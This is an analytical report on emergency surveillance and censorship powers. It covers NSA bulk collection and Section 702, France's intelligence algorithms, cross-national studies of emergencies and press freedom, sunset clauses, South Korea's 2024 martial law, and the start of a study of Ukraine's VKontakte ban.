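On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-interception service, to collect communications inside the United States without the court orders required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The NSA collected the content of calls and emails when one party was abroad and the agency suspected a link to terrorism. It also collected metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when.

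Each authorisation lasted about 45 days. Bush renewed the programme more than forty times over five years, each time after intelligence officials wrote a new assessment of the terrorist threat. The short authorisations resembled a sunset clause, but the officials who judged whether the danger continued worked for the government that wanted the programme.

In March 2004 James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to certify part of the programme as lawful. Bush renewed it anyway, and changed it only after Comey and other officials prepared to resign. The government then began placing the programme under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, and the government placed the rest of the programme under the court over the next thirteen months.

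| What the NSA collected | When a court first approved it | Later legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata in bulk | July 2004 | The same kind of court order | The NSA stopped in 2011 |
| Telephone records in bulk | May 2006 | Section 215 of the Patriot Act | The NSA stopped in November 2015 |
| Content of calls and emails | January 2007 | A temporary law in 2007, then Section 702 of FISA from July 2008 | Still collecting |

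The courts' approval brought rules and some outside supervision, but the NSA kept most of the surveillance it had begun under the president's order. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reviewed the original programme and found that most of the intelligence officials they interviewed struggled to name specific counter-terrorism successes to which it had directly contributed.

### Telephone records under Section 215

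Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that practically every American's call records were relevant, because the NSA could not search for unknown connections without the whole set. The records included the two numbers, the time and the length of each call, but no names or conversation. The NSA kept them for five years.

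An analyst began with a "seed", a telephone number reasonably suspected of being linked to a terrorist group. The software then listed every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and so on for up to three "hops". If each number has 75 contacts, the first hop adds 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. President Obama cut the limit to two hops in January 2014, which in this example reduces the numbers reached by almost 99 per cent.

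The NSA also ran an alert list, which automatically compared each day's incoming records with numbers of interest. The government had told the court that every number on the list met the suspicion test. In early 2009 it admitted that only 1,935 of 17,835 did. For several months afterward, Judge Reggie Walton made the NSA seek permission for searches case by case. The system did only simple matching, but for almost three years its supervisors misunderstood how it worked.

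After Snowden's disclosures, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, examined classified files on the cases the government considered successes. In January 2014 it reported that it found no instance in which the telephone programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In one case the programme had arguably identified an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali armed group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI could have found him without the programme.

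Defenders of the programme answered that it should not be judged only by the plots it had thwarted. They said investigators could also use bulk records to establish quickly that a foreign plot had no American branch, and then concentrate elsewhere. The board accepted that this had some value but did not think it justified keeping everyone's records. It also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in May 2015.

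### The reform and its successor

Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next day, and at the end of June the secret court allowed bulk collection to resume for a transition period that ended in November. After that, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those within two hops of a specific number that the court had approved.

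The reform reduced what the NSA held, but in 2017 the agency still received about 534 million records for 40 targets, an average of about 13 million per target. The 534 million total counts records, not people, and includes many duplicates because two companies may report the same call.

In 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it announced that it was deleting every record obtained under the new system since 2015. It shut the system down early in 2019. The oversight board later found that the system had cost about $100 million and contributed to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. One of those two led to a new investigation.

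The NSA had already stopped using the programme, but in August 2019 the Trump administration asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent in case the programme became useful again. Congress extended the authority for three months, and it lapsed on 15 March 2020 when the two chambers could not agree on a wider bill. Officials may still use the old Section 215 for investigations that began before that date.

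### Section 702, which Congress kept renewing

Section 702 lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. An analyst enters a "selector", such as an email address, and the company hands over that person's messages. A secret court approves the general procedures once a year but does not see the individual targets. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the NSA also collects that person's side of the conversation. U.S. agencies collect communications from hundreds of thousands of foreigners under the law each year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

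The FBI can search part of this collection for Americans without a warrant, and it has misused that power. A court opinion released in 2023 described a search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI also searched for people arrested during the racial-justice protests of 2020. These incidents are the closest the American record comes to information control, because officials searched intercepted messages for people who had taken part in politics.

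Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time with a new expiry date. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searches on Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. That year's renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Three days before then, lawmakers of both parties who wanted the warrant rule forced the leadership to accept an extension of only ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that backed them. Congress later moved the date to 12 June.

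President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. In early June, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House also failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and left for recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The law expired on 12 June.

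Collection continued after the expiry date. The statute lets it run until the court's latest annual approval ends on 17 March 2027, nine months after the expiry, and companies must still hand over messages until then. Some lawmakers feared that companies would refuse to cooperate and go to court, but McDaniel reported that people on all sides of the dispute expected such challenges to fail eventually.

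In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were pressing to renew the surveillance law before the new members arrived. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming majority would probably reform the law. Senator Ron Wyden, who has led the opposition to the law for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform. The dispute was unresolved as of 20 November.

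### Why one programme ended

The telephone programme and Section 702 both had expiry dates, and Snowden exposed both in the same month, so neither an expiry date nor publicity alone can explain why only the telephone programme ended.

The most obvious difference between the two programmes is their usefulness. The oversight board found no plot that the telephone records had stopped, but in July 2014 it judged that Section 702 had helped to discover and disrupt several. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The government wants the law renewed, and its figure does not show how many items would have been missing without it. Still, nobody could have produced such a figure for the telephone programme.

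Bulk telephone collection covered nearly every American voter directly, so a member of Congress could tell constituents that ending it would end the collection of their own records. Section 702 targets foreigners, who cannot vote, and collects Americans' communications as a by-product.

A further reason is that the NSA had substitutes. Officials could still subpoena a named suspect's telephone records, and the NSA still collected data abroad. The internet metadata programme supports this explanation. The NSA closed it in 2011, two years before the public learned of it, and according to documents that *The New York Times* obtained in 2015, the agency could by then get much of the same information abroad or through Section 702. An agency may willingly give up a programme when it can still get the information another way, and in that case the end of the programme is weak evidence of how much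 the agency can see.

The American record cannot show which of these explanations is right, because each would account for the programme's end. The programme was useless, unpopular and easy to replace, yet ending it took fourteen years. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the board that had assessed its usefulness, which left the board without enough members to issue such assessments.

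### How a French algorithm works

The French Parliament created the intelligence technique commonly called "the algorithm" in the law of 24 July 2015. The government was already preparing an intelligence law when gunmen killed 17 people in January 2015, in attacks that began at the newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*, and it hurried the bill through afterwards.

The software processes connection data, the French term for metadata, as the data pass through telecom operators' networks. It looks for a pattern of behaviour that someone has defined in advance and that might be a "weak signal" of a threat. The Sénat's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), a summary by the upper house's law committee, and testimony from the oversight commission describe the following steps:

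1. An intelligence service designs an algorithm and asks the prime minister to authorise it. The Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), an independent oversight body, examines the design and gives an opinion.
2. A separate office under the prime minister, the Groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC), runs the algorithm. The service that asked for it cannot see the data.
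3. When someone's data match the pattern, the software produces an alert, or "hit", without a name.
4. The service must make another request, again with an opinion from the CNCTR, to learn who the person is.
5. If it then wants to tap that person's phone, it needs a further authorisation.

The official phrase "predetermined parameters" suggests rules written by people rather than a classifier trained on examples, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the parameters are secret.

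Vincent Mazauric, who heads the CNCTR, told deputies in September 2025 that the technique was not mass surveillance and that an algorithm checks the behaviour of a defined group of people, not the whole population, for certain signals (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 94*, 2025). But the GIC's software may have to process many people's traffic to find that group. Whether that is mass surveillance depends on whether one counts the people whose data the software scans or the people whose names a service learns. A chilling effect probably depends more on the number scanned, since outsiders do not know which groups the algorithms cover.

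Rare threats make this kind of search difficult. Suppose an algorithm scans ten million people, of whom 100 are planning violence. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. This produces about 1,000 false positives, so more than nine in ten alerts concern innocent people. The anonymity step protects those people if the CNCTR refuses weak requests. Mazauric said that the commission would reject an algorithm that was too broad and question the need for one so narrow that it produced an alert only every six months.

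### From trial to permanent power

The 2015 law allowed the algorithm to be used only against terrorism, in a trial due to end on 31 December 2018. The CNCTR first approved a working algorithm in October 2017, a few weeks before France ended the state of emergency it had declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The technique has therefore been used almost entirely since that emergency ended.

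The government argued that it had too little experience to judge the trial because the services had started so late. Parliament extended the trial to the end of 2020 and then to the end of 2021. The law of 30 July 2021 made the technique permanent.

In October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a state may automatically analyse everyone's connection data only while it faces a real and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, and only with independent review. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court decided that the country faced such a threat. The condition still applies, but the French government can easily meet it because it has reported a serious terrorist threat every year since 2015.

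The 2021 law also allowed the algorithms to use URLs, the full addresses of web pages. A URL often shows what a person is reading, and the address of a search page can contain the words the person typed. The CNCTR calls URLs "mixed" data because they combine routing information with content.

The French parliament then widened the purposes of the surveillance. In 2024 it added national defence and foreign interference, until 1 July 2028. In 2025 it voted to add organised crime, through article 15 of a law against drug trafficking. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group, asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, to strike down that article and several others. The group argued that the law's surveillance measures went far beyond drug trafficking.

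On 12 June 2025 the Council struck down article 15 and the 2021 URL clause, which it had never examined because nobody had referred the 2021 law to it. The Council held that URLs could reveal the content of communications on a large scale and that Parliament had not set tight enough limits. The services had not yet used any URLs in an algorithm, and Mazauric thought this had influenced the judges. If he was right, the power was easier to remove because no programme depended on it.

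The government tried again within a year. Article 18 of a military programming bill, introduced in April 2026, restored URLs and added organised crime until 1 July 2029. The version before the Senate's law committee that May allowed only three kinds of URL: those leading to pages about the threat, such as a terrorist group's website; those leading to resources believed, for serious reasons, to be used for the threat, such as searches containing revealing keywords; and those with technical features typical of a particular attack. It also extended the CNCTR's time to examine a new algorithm from 72 hours to 30 days, or 45 days if the algorithm used URLs.

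Deputies had added a rule requiring a service that significantly altered an algorithm's parameters to apply as if for a new one. The Senate committee deleted the rule as confusing and instead gave the CNCTR seven days to review every renewal. The committee wanted services to be able to make small adjustments quickly. But small adjustments can add up to a large change, which a seven-day check of each one may miss.

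Parliament passed the bill that summer, and the text appeared in the Journal officiel de la République française (2026) on 18 August, after another ruling by the Constitutional Council. The committee's version was a draft, so it is evidence of what the government and the senators wanted, not of the final rules on algorithms. Under another article of the draft, a form of prior review, current and former officers of the six specialised intelligence services would have to submit any book or film about their service's activities to the minister before showing it to anyone else.

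### What the French overseers publish

The number of algorithms is public. Three were running by the end of 2018. In September 2025 Mazauric said that the CNCTR had approved six and that five were working, and by June 2026 six were in service, according to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026).

The public knows far less about what the algorithms have caught. The government sent its assessment of their use against terrorism to the chairs of four parliamentary committees. The CNCTR's 2024 report included a study of the technique, which Mazauric described as everything the commission could make public. During work on the 2026 bill, a committee of deputies adopted *Amendement n° CL25* (Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026), which would send Parliament's intelligence delegation a version of the government's reports with examples of algorithms in use. France has published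 nothing like the American board's case-by-case review, so outsiders cannot tell whether its algorithms resemble Section 702 or the telephone programme.

The CNCTR estimates that the services monitored 24,308 people across all techniques in 2024, with a margin of error of 10 per cent. Over ten years that number rose by 20 per cent, while the number of techniques used rose by 48 per cent. Mazauric took the slower growth in people as a sign of restraint, but it also means that the services now use more techniques per person. Requests to hack into devices, among the most intrusive techniques, led to 2,418 opinions in 2020 and 5,715 in 2024, according to a paper by the intelligence delegation on the website of the Sénat (2026).

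Fourteen CNCTR officials handle about 100,000 requests a year, more than 30 each per working day, and carry out 120 to 130 inspections. Mazauric warned that the commission would soon reach capacity. The DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, has supplied the commission with tools for its checks on the surveillance of international communications, according to Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* (2026). The tools probably make the checks faster, but they also make the commission dependent on equipment from a service it oversees.

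### Scoring the programmes

The scores below rate each programme on the four parts of reversibility, from 0 (nothing has been undone) to 3 (everything has been undone). They are judgements based on the public record as of early December 2026.

| Programme | Law | Organisation | Data | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone records (Section 215 and its successor) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| US content collection (Section 702) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
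| French algorithms | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The telephone programme gets full marks for law because Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 in 2015 and let the replacement lapse in 2020, but its other scores are lower. The NSA closed the system but kept the organisation behind it and its working relations with the telephone companies, which it needs for other collection. It deleted the replacement's records but preserved the older bulk records for lawsuits over the programme, and nobody can take back the leads it had already sent to other agencies. It disconnected its software from the companies' domestic records but continued to use similar software to trace contacts in data from abroad.

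Section 702 scores 1 for law because the statute has expired but the collection continues. Its data and software scores reflect the end of one NSA practice, scanning internet traffic for messages that mentioned a target's address even if the target had neither sent nor received them. After repeated breaches of the court's rules, the NSA stopped this in April 2017 and deleted most of what it had gathered that way. In 2024, Congress withdrew the authority to restart it.

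The French score for law rests on the Constitutional Council's 2025 ruling, though by the following spring the government was trying to reverse its effect. The data score is higher because the French system stores little, which leaves less to delete at the end. The 2015 law requires the services to destroy the data behind an alert within 60 days unless they find serious evidence of a threat. The software score is 0 because more algorithms are running than ever.

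Prime Minister Michel Debré secretly set up the GIC, the office that runs the algorithms, in 1960, during the Algerian war, to centralise telephone tapping. Parliament did not pass a law on such taps until 1991. When France wanted to use algorithms in 2015, it already had an organisation, created during an earlier emergency, that could run them.

The scores should not be added together, because a total would give a deleted database the same weight as a repealed law, even though a government can rebuild the database in a few months if the law still allows it. Section 702 and the French algorithms are still in use, so their low scores partly reflect that neither government has tried to end them.

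### How far two countries can take the argument

Two countries are too few to show how often emergency surveillance becomes permanent. The United States and France are also unusual in having strong courts and a press that can publish secrets. The American programmes are well known largely because of leaks and the official inquiries that followed, so programmes that no one leaked, or that ended quietly like the internet metadata collection, are underrepresented. Comparative studies of many countries and laws are better evidence on whether sunset clauses work.

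Neither country's record shows what would have happened without the attacks. France was already drafting its law, and the NSA would have wanted access to internet traffic anyway as communications moved to American companies' networks. The emergencies may have had more effect on when these powers were adopted, and with how little debate, than on whether they were adopted.

The end of the American telephone programme shows that governments do sometimes give up automated surveillance, but Section 702 and the French trial show that an expiry date does not guarantee a programme will end. The American and French records both concern metadata and targeted interception in countries at peace at home. Neither country has used a language model to read everyone's public messages. If a state under bombardment did so, its citizens might tolerate more surveillance than Americans did in 2015.

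## Comparative studies of what follows an emergency

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied what usually follows an emergency by comparing dozens of countries or thousands of court cases. The data usually record whether a government declared a state of emergency and how experts scored the country's democracy or press, but not whether the government opened letters or blocked websites. Most of the results therefore concern emergencies in general, and only the work on press freedom and free-speech cases bears directly on information control.

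### The ratchet and its critics

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government in the United States grew in jumps. A war or depression expands the state, which later shrinks but not to its old size, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. By the usual measures, the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, a think tank long associated with Higgs. Econlib's *Government Growth*, an encyclopedia entry that restates the argument, traces the growth that remains after each crisis to statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. Its example is New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. The Espionage Act is another example.

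The economist Tyler Cowen objected that most of this growth would probably have happened without the wars. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy, according to the passage quoted by Econlib (2014). This is a good objection to Higgs's figures on the size of government, but a weaker one to a claim about censorship, because a state can pay generous pensions without censoring its citizens. Sweden's neutral government banned some newspapers from public transport during the Second World War, but in 1949 the country adopted a stronger Freedom of the Press Act.

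Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, argue that there is no systematic ratchet that keeps emergency powers in place after the emergency ends. They are American law professors who think judges should mostly defer to the government in an emergency. Their opponents want courts to enforce the constitution as strictly in war as in peace, partly because they expect relaxed rules to stay relaxed. Posner and Vermeule reply that nobody has identified a mechanism that works in only one direction. The voters and legislators who granted a power can take it away again, and people may tire of restrictions as easily as get used to them. A power that survives is not necessarily a mistake, since a government may have learned during the crisis that it was useful. Posner and Vermeule are just as sceptical of a "libertarian ratchet", the idea that each war brings milder repression than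 the last because societies learn from their excesses.

The American record on speech fits neither a ratchet toward government power nor one toward liberty. Between 1919 and 1969, the Supreme Court came to protect speech like Eugene Debs's, while Congress widened the Espionage Act's provisions on secrets. No ratchet is therefore universal, at least for information powers. The record is still consistent with a weaker claim, that particular powers persist when nobody has both a motive and the votes to remove them. Vermeule (2008) points out that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and that the question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would have given them. Measuring any excess requires a view of the right amount, which no data set contains.

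### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries over the same years and found an increase of 59 per cent. The size of this change shows that the estimate depends on choices in the analysis. The increase is also relative, so a 75 per cent rise would take a 4 per cent annual risk of erosion, for example, to 7 per cent.

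The harder problem is selection, because whatever leads governments to declare emergencies may also damage democracy. Suppose that 40 of 200 democracies are fragile, with violent politics or leaders who resent the courts, and the other 160 are sound. Half of the fragile ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones decline whether or not they declare an emergency, so emergencies do no harm in this example.

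| Democracies | Declared an emergency | Declined after declaring | Did not declare | Declined without declaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fragile | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 160 sound | 40 | 2 | 120 | 6 |
| All 200 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 140 | 16 (11.4%) |

A researcher who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that emergencies made decline 75 per cent more likely, because fragile countries declare them twice as often. Comparing fragile countries only with each other removes this error, but the researcher has to know which countries are fragile. Researchers can easily measure poverty and past coups, but not whether a president already intends to dismantle the courts. Lührmann and Rooney made much the same point in the first version of their paper, when they compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse.

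Causation can also run the other way. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* draws on constitutions and amendments since 1816 and argues that strong emergency powers tempt leaders to invite crises that would let them use those powers. The emergency itself may also matter less than the changes that accompany it. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might lead to democratic decline: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics. The essay tentatively concludes that the last two are more likely.

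Case comparisons can trace such routes more closely than statistics can. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, each of which had at least 15 consecutive years of democracy before it declined. Hungary has had successive emergencies since 2015, over migration, the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine, and these often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis. Turkey is the clearest example of information control in the group. Its government used the emergency of 2016–18, which followed a failed coup, to close media outlets and intimidate journalists while it purged the civil service and the judiciary.

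The researchers chose the five countries because democracy had declined in each. The sample includes no country that declared an emergency and recovered, so it cannot show how dangerous emergencies are. Dagan and Benvenisty accept that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

### Attacks and earthquakes

Researchers can start from terrorist attacks and natural disasters, events that a government did not order. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, compared 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and governments were less inclined to declare one in an election year. Declarations generally led to substantially more repression. Countries already under an emergency suffered more attacks afterwards. This might mean that emergencies fail to prevent violence or provoke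 it, or equally that governments declare them when they have good reason to expect more attacks.

Governments do not choose natural disasters, so studies of disasters avoid part of this problem. In *State of Emergency*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They compared up to 122 countries hit by natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, scoring each constitution on how easily the executive could declare an emergency and on what powers it then gained, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights or censoring the media. The more powers the constitution offered, the more people died for a given number affected. They think the most likely explanation is that governments abuse these provisions for other purposes.

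The results were the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which weakens that explanation because unused powers are unlikely to have caused deaths. Generous emergency clauses may instead be more common in badly governed countries. The result is also weak evidence about censorship, since clauses that let governments suspend basic rights drove it.

### What happens to the press

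The closest cross-national evidence on information control comes from the same two economists. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Constitutionalized Media Freedom during Emergencies* (2024) found that press freedom declined after terrorist attacks, and that explicit constitutional guarantees of media freedom or judicial independence did not soften the decline. The study covers up to 83 countries between 1993 and 2013 and uses press-freedom scores from Freedom House, an American organisation whose experts rate each country on 23 questions.

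The fall in press freedom was, if anything, larger where the constitution gave the highest court more formal independence. This is plausible because formal and actual independence are barely correlated. Denmark has some of the weakest written guarantees of judicial independence in the sample, yet in practice it keeps politicians out of the appointment of judges. A country may write elaborate guarantees into its constitution because it has had trouble with interference in its courts.

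Bjørnskov and Voigt estimate that doubling the number of attacks lowers press freedom by about half a standard deviation. But their estimates for countries whose constitutions allow censorship in an emergency imply a fall of only about half a point on a 100-point scale. In countries whose constitutions forbid it, the estimated effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though the two groups did not differ significantly. These results therefore do not establish whether a constitutional ban on emergency censorship works.

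The most troubling result is that earlier attacks had about the same effect on press freedom as recent ones, which suggests that the restrictions tended to stay. This is the closest there is to a measured ratchet effect in information control, though the effect is small. The press freedom scores are also expert judgements, and experts may lower a country's score because an attack drew attention to its press laws. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether a formal declaration of emergency explained the lower scores and found that it did not.

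A later study by the same researchers, covering counter-terrorism laws in 82 countries from 1970 to 2014, found that doubling the number of attacks raised the probability of a new law by about 15 per cent. The new laws had no robust effect on civil liberties or media censorship, but the attacks were associated with declines in every measure. Governments seem to have tightened control directly, using powers and habits they already had. The data count new laws but don't measure how severe they were or whether anyone enforced them.

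Restricting speech may not improve security either. Eskildsen and Bjørnskov, in *Does Freedom of Expression Cause Less Terrorism?*, compared 162 countries from 1970 to 2016 and found that democracies with freer public discussion had less terrorism. Selection applies here as well, because peaceful countries can more easily allow free discussion. All of this work concerns terrorism, not invasion. A government whose cities are under missile fire has stronger reasons to restrict reporting, but it can also more easily use security as an excuse.

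### The Supreme Court in wartime

Constitutional guarantees protect people in wartime only if judges apply them. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) tested whether the US Supreme Court applies them in wartime, using 3,344 civil-rights and civil-liberties cases decided between 1941 and 2001, about 23 per cent of which it heard during a war.

The researchers used a technique called matching, which paired each case decided in wartime with a similar one decided in peacetime. They took account of how liberal the Court was, how the lower court had ruled, whether the case was nationally important and when the justices decided it. Any remaining difference in outcomes should then reflect the war, but only if the researchers matched on everything that matters. Wartime governments may bring or settle cases differently in ways that no database records.

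In cases unrelated to the war, people claiming rights violations were about ten percentage points less likely to win during a war. Such claimants had won about 49 per cent of the time since 1953, so the drop is substantial. It extended to race and sex discrimination cases and to First Amendment cases, which include those on speech and the press. The effect was consistent during the Second World War and small during the Vietnam War.

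In *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues found no detectable difference, among cases arising from the war itself, between those decided during the war and those decided after it. They argue that in such cases the justices stop weighing security against liberty and ask whether Congress authorised what the president did. If they are right, a wartime censor acting under a statute would be much safer in court than one relying on presidential authority alone.

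But only 62 of the 3,344 cases arose directly from a war. Even if half of those came during the fighting and half after it, the claimants' success rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before one could rule out chance. A ten-point effect, like the one in ordinary cases, would be too small to detect. The finding is better read as an absence of evidence than as proof that the Court treats war cases evenly. These 62 cases are also the most relevant ones for a newspaper challenging wartime censorship.

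The result for ordinary cases also suggests that wartime habits could persist through precedent, because rulings made during a war become precedents for peacetime. Epstein and colleagues advise judges to consider giving such rulings less weight.

### Do expiry dates produce a real review?

Research on sunset clauses consists mainly of case studies, most of them written by lawyers about a few well-known statutes. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that American sunset clauses made counter-terrorism laws more likely to become entrenched. On this account, legislators who doubted a bill could vote for it because it would expire, so bills passed that would otherwise have failed or been milder. When the expiry date came, the calmer atmosphere they had counted on had not arrived and the president still dominated counter-terrorism policy, so the law continued.

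British debates on renewing anti-terrorism laws seem to have been routine. The House of Commons usually limited them to 90 minutes, and speakers spent much of that time complaining that it was too short, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016). When the Lords debated the renewal of indefinite detention for foreign terrorist suspects in 2003, four members spoke, including the minister. Thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders in 2006, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. Parliament eventually dropped both powers, but not because of the renewal debates. The country's highest court ruled against indefinite detention in December 2004, and a new government replaced control orders in 2011.

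Blackbourn and McGarrity predicted in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) that the sunset clause on the Australian intelligence service's powers to question and detain people would have little effect on the law. They were partly right. In 2020 Australia abolished the detention power, which the service had never used, but extended the questioning power to espionage and foreign interference. *Approach with Caution* (2021) argues more generally that sunset clauses without effective review can help emergency powers become part of ordinary law.

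*The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) makes the best case for sunset provisions. Congress normally needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto and repeal a power that the president wants to keep. A power with an expiry date lapses unless majorities in both chambers renew it. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq, but the Senate never voted on the bill and the authorisation stayed in force. If it had needed renewal that year, the House alone could have ended it by declining to renew it.

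That example assumes that members would have voted the same way. A vote for a repeal that will probably stall in the Senate carries little political risk, whereas letting a war power lapse has consequences that an opponent can use at the next election. Lauenroth's evidence from Section 702 is firmer. Congress added privacy protections when it renewed the surveillance law in January 2018, by 256 votes to 164 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate. Both margins fell short of two-thirds, so a president could have blocked the same changes with a veto if they had been a separate bill.

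Canada's experience helps reconcile the two sides. Forcese (2008), in *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, notes that Parliament passed the Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 in just over two months. The Act set two investigative powers to expire in early 2007, as Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* describes. The governing party had no majority, and in February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 to let the powers lapse. Parliament restored them in 2013, when the same party had a majority.

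A sunset clause gives legislators leverage but no reason to use it. They are most likely to use it when the executive does not control the chamber or its own party splits, as happened with Section 702 in 2026. The French algorithms and the Israeli broadcaster law both outlived their original deadlines. Nobody has yet compared a large set of expiring powers with similar permanent ones, which would be necessary to estimate how much difference the clauses make.

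### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's parliament had a stronger check on emergency powers than an expiry date. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, claiming he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. There was no fighting. The army's first decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, placed all media and publications under the control of the martial-law command, and prohibited "fake news" and the manipulation of public opinion. Soldiers went to the parliament and the election commission.

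South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it. Some members climbed the fence to get into the Assembly. At about one in the morning, roughly two and a half hours after President Yoon declared martial law, the 190 members present voted unanimously to end it. Yoon complied before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

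The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* attributes the vote's success partly to large crowds, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces. Opposition parties also held 192 of the 300 seats, and 18 members of Yoon's own party voted with them. Broadcasters and people with phones kept transmitting from the scene despite the decree, which helped bring the crowds. The episode shows that a legislature can cancel media controls within hours, but not whether editors would have obeyed the command if it had lasted a week.

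The US Congress has no equivalent. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which had let Congress cancel executive action without the president's signature.

A veto like South Korea's would also be harder to use in a real war. Yoon was unpopular, and few people believed his claim of an emergency. Epstein and colleagues reproduce polls showing that approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 to 86 per cent in the week of the September 2001 attacks. A legislature could legally cancel the emergency powers of a leader that popular, but its members would risk their seats.

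## Measured effects of blocking foreign media and platforms

A ban on one broadcaster or social network is easier to study than a whole emergency because it usually has a known start date and a known border. Researchers can compare people before and after the ban, and with similar people outside its reach. If the two groups behaved alike before the ban, the difference between them afterwards is a fair estimate of its effect.

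Most of these estimates are of reach, or how many people see, visit or share the banned material. Governments hope that people who see less enemy propaganda will believe less of it, and that this will make the country safer. Researchers have rarely tested either hope, and people can stop visiting a website without changing their opinions.

### VKontakte in Ukraine

When Ukraine's government blocked the social network VKontakte in May 2017, it had 16 million users in the country by its owner's count (The Moscow Times, 2017). Officials wanted to protect national security, restrict "anti-Ukrainian" propaganda and safeguard Ukrainians' data, according to Freedom House's *Should Ukraine drop sanctions against Russian tech companies*. Ukrainians could still legally get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place, often another country.

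Yevgeniy Golovchenko, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, used Crimea as a comparison because Russia had annexed it in 2014 and Ukraine's block on VKontakte did not apply there. *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* compares the number of posts that VKontakte users in Crimea put on their own pages each day with the number from users living up to 50 kilometres north of the Crimean border. The two groups had followed similar posting trends before the ban, which took most users by surprise.

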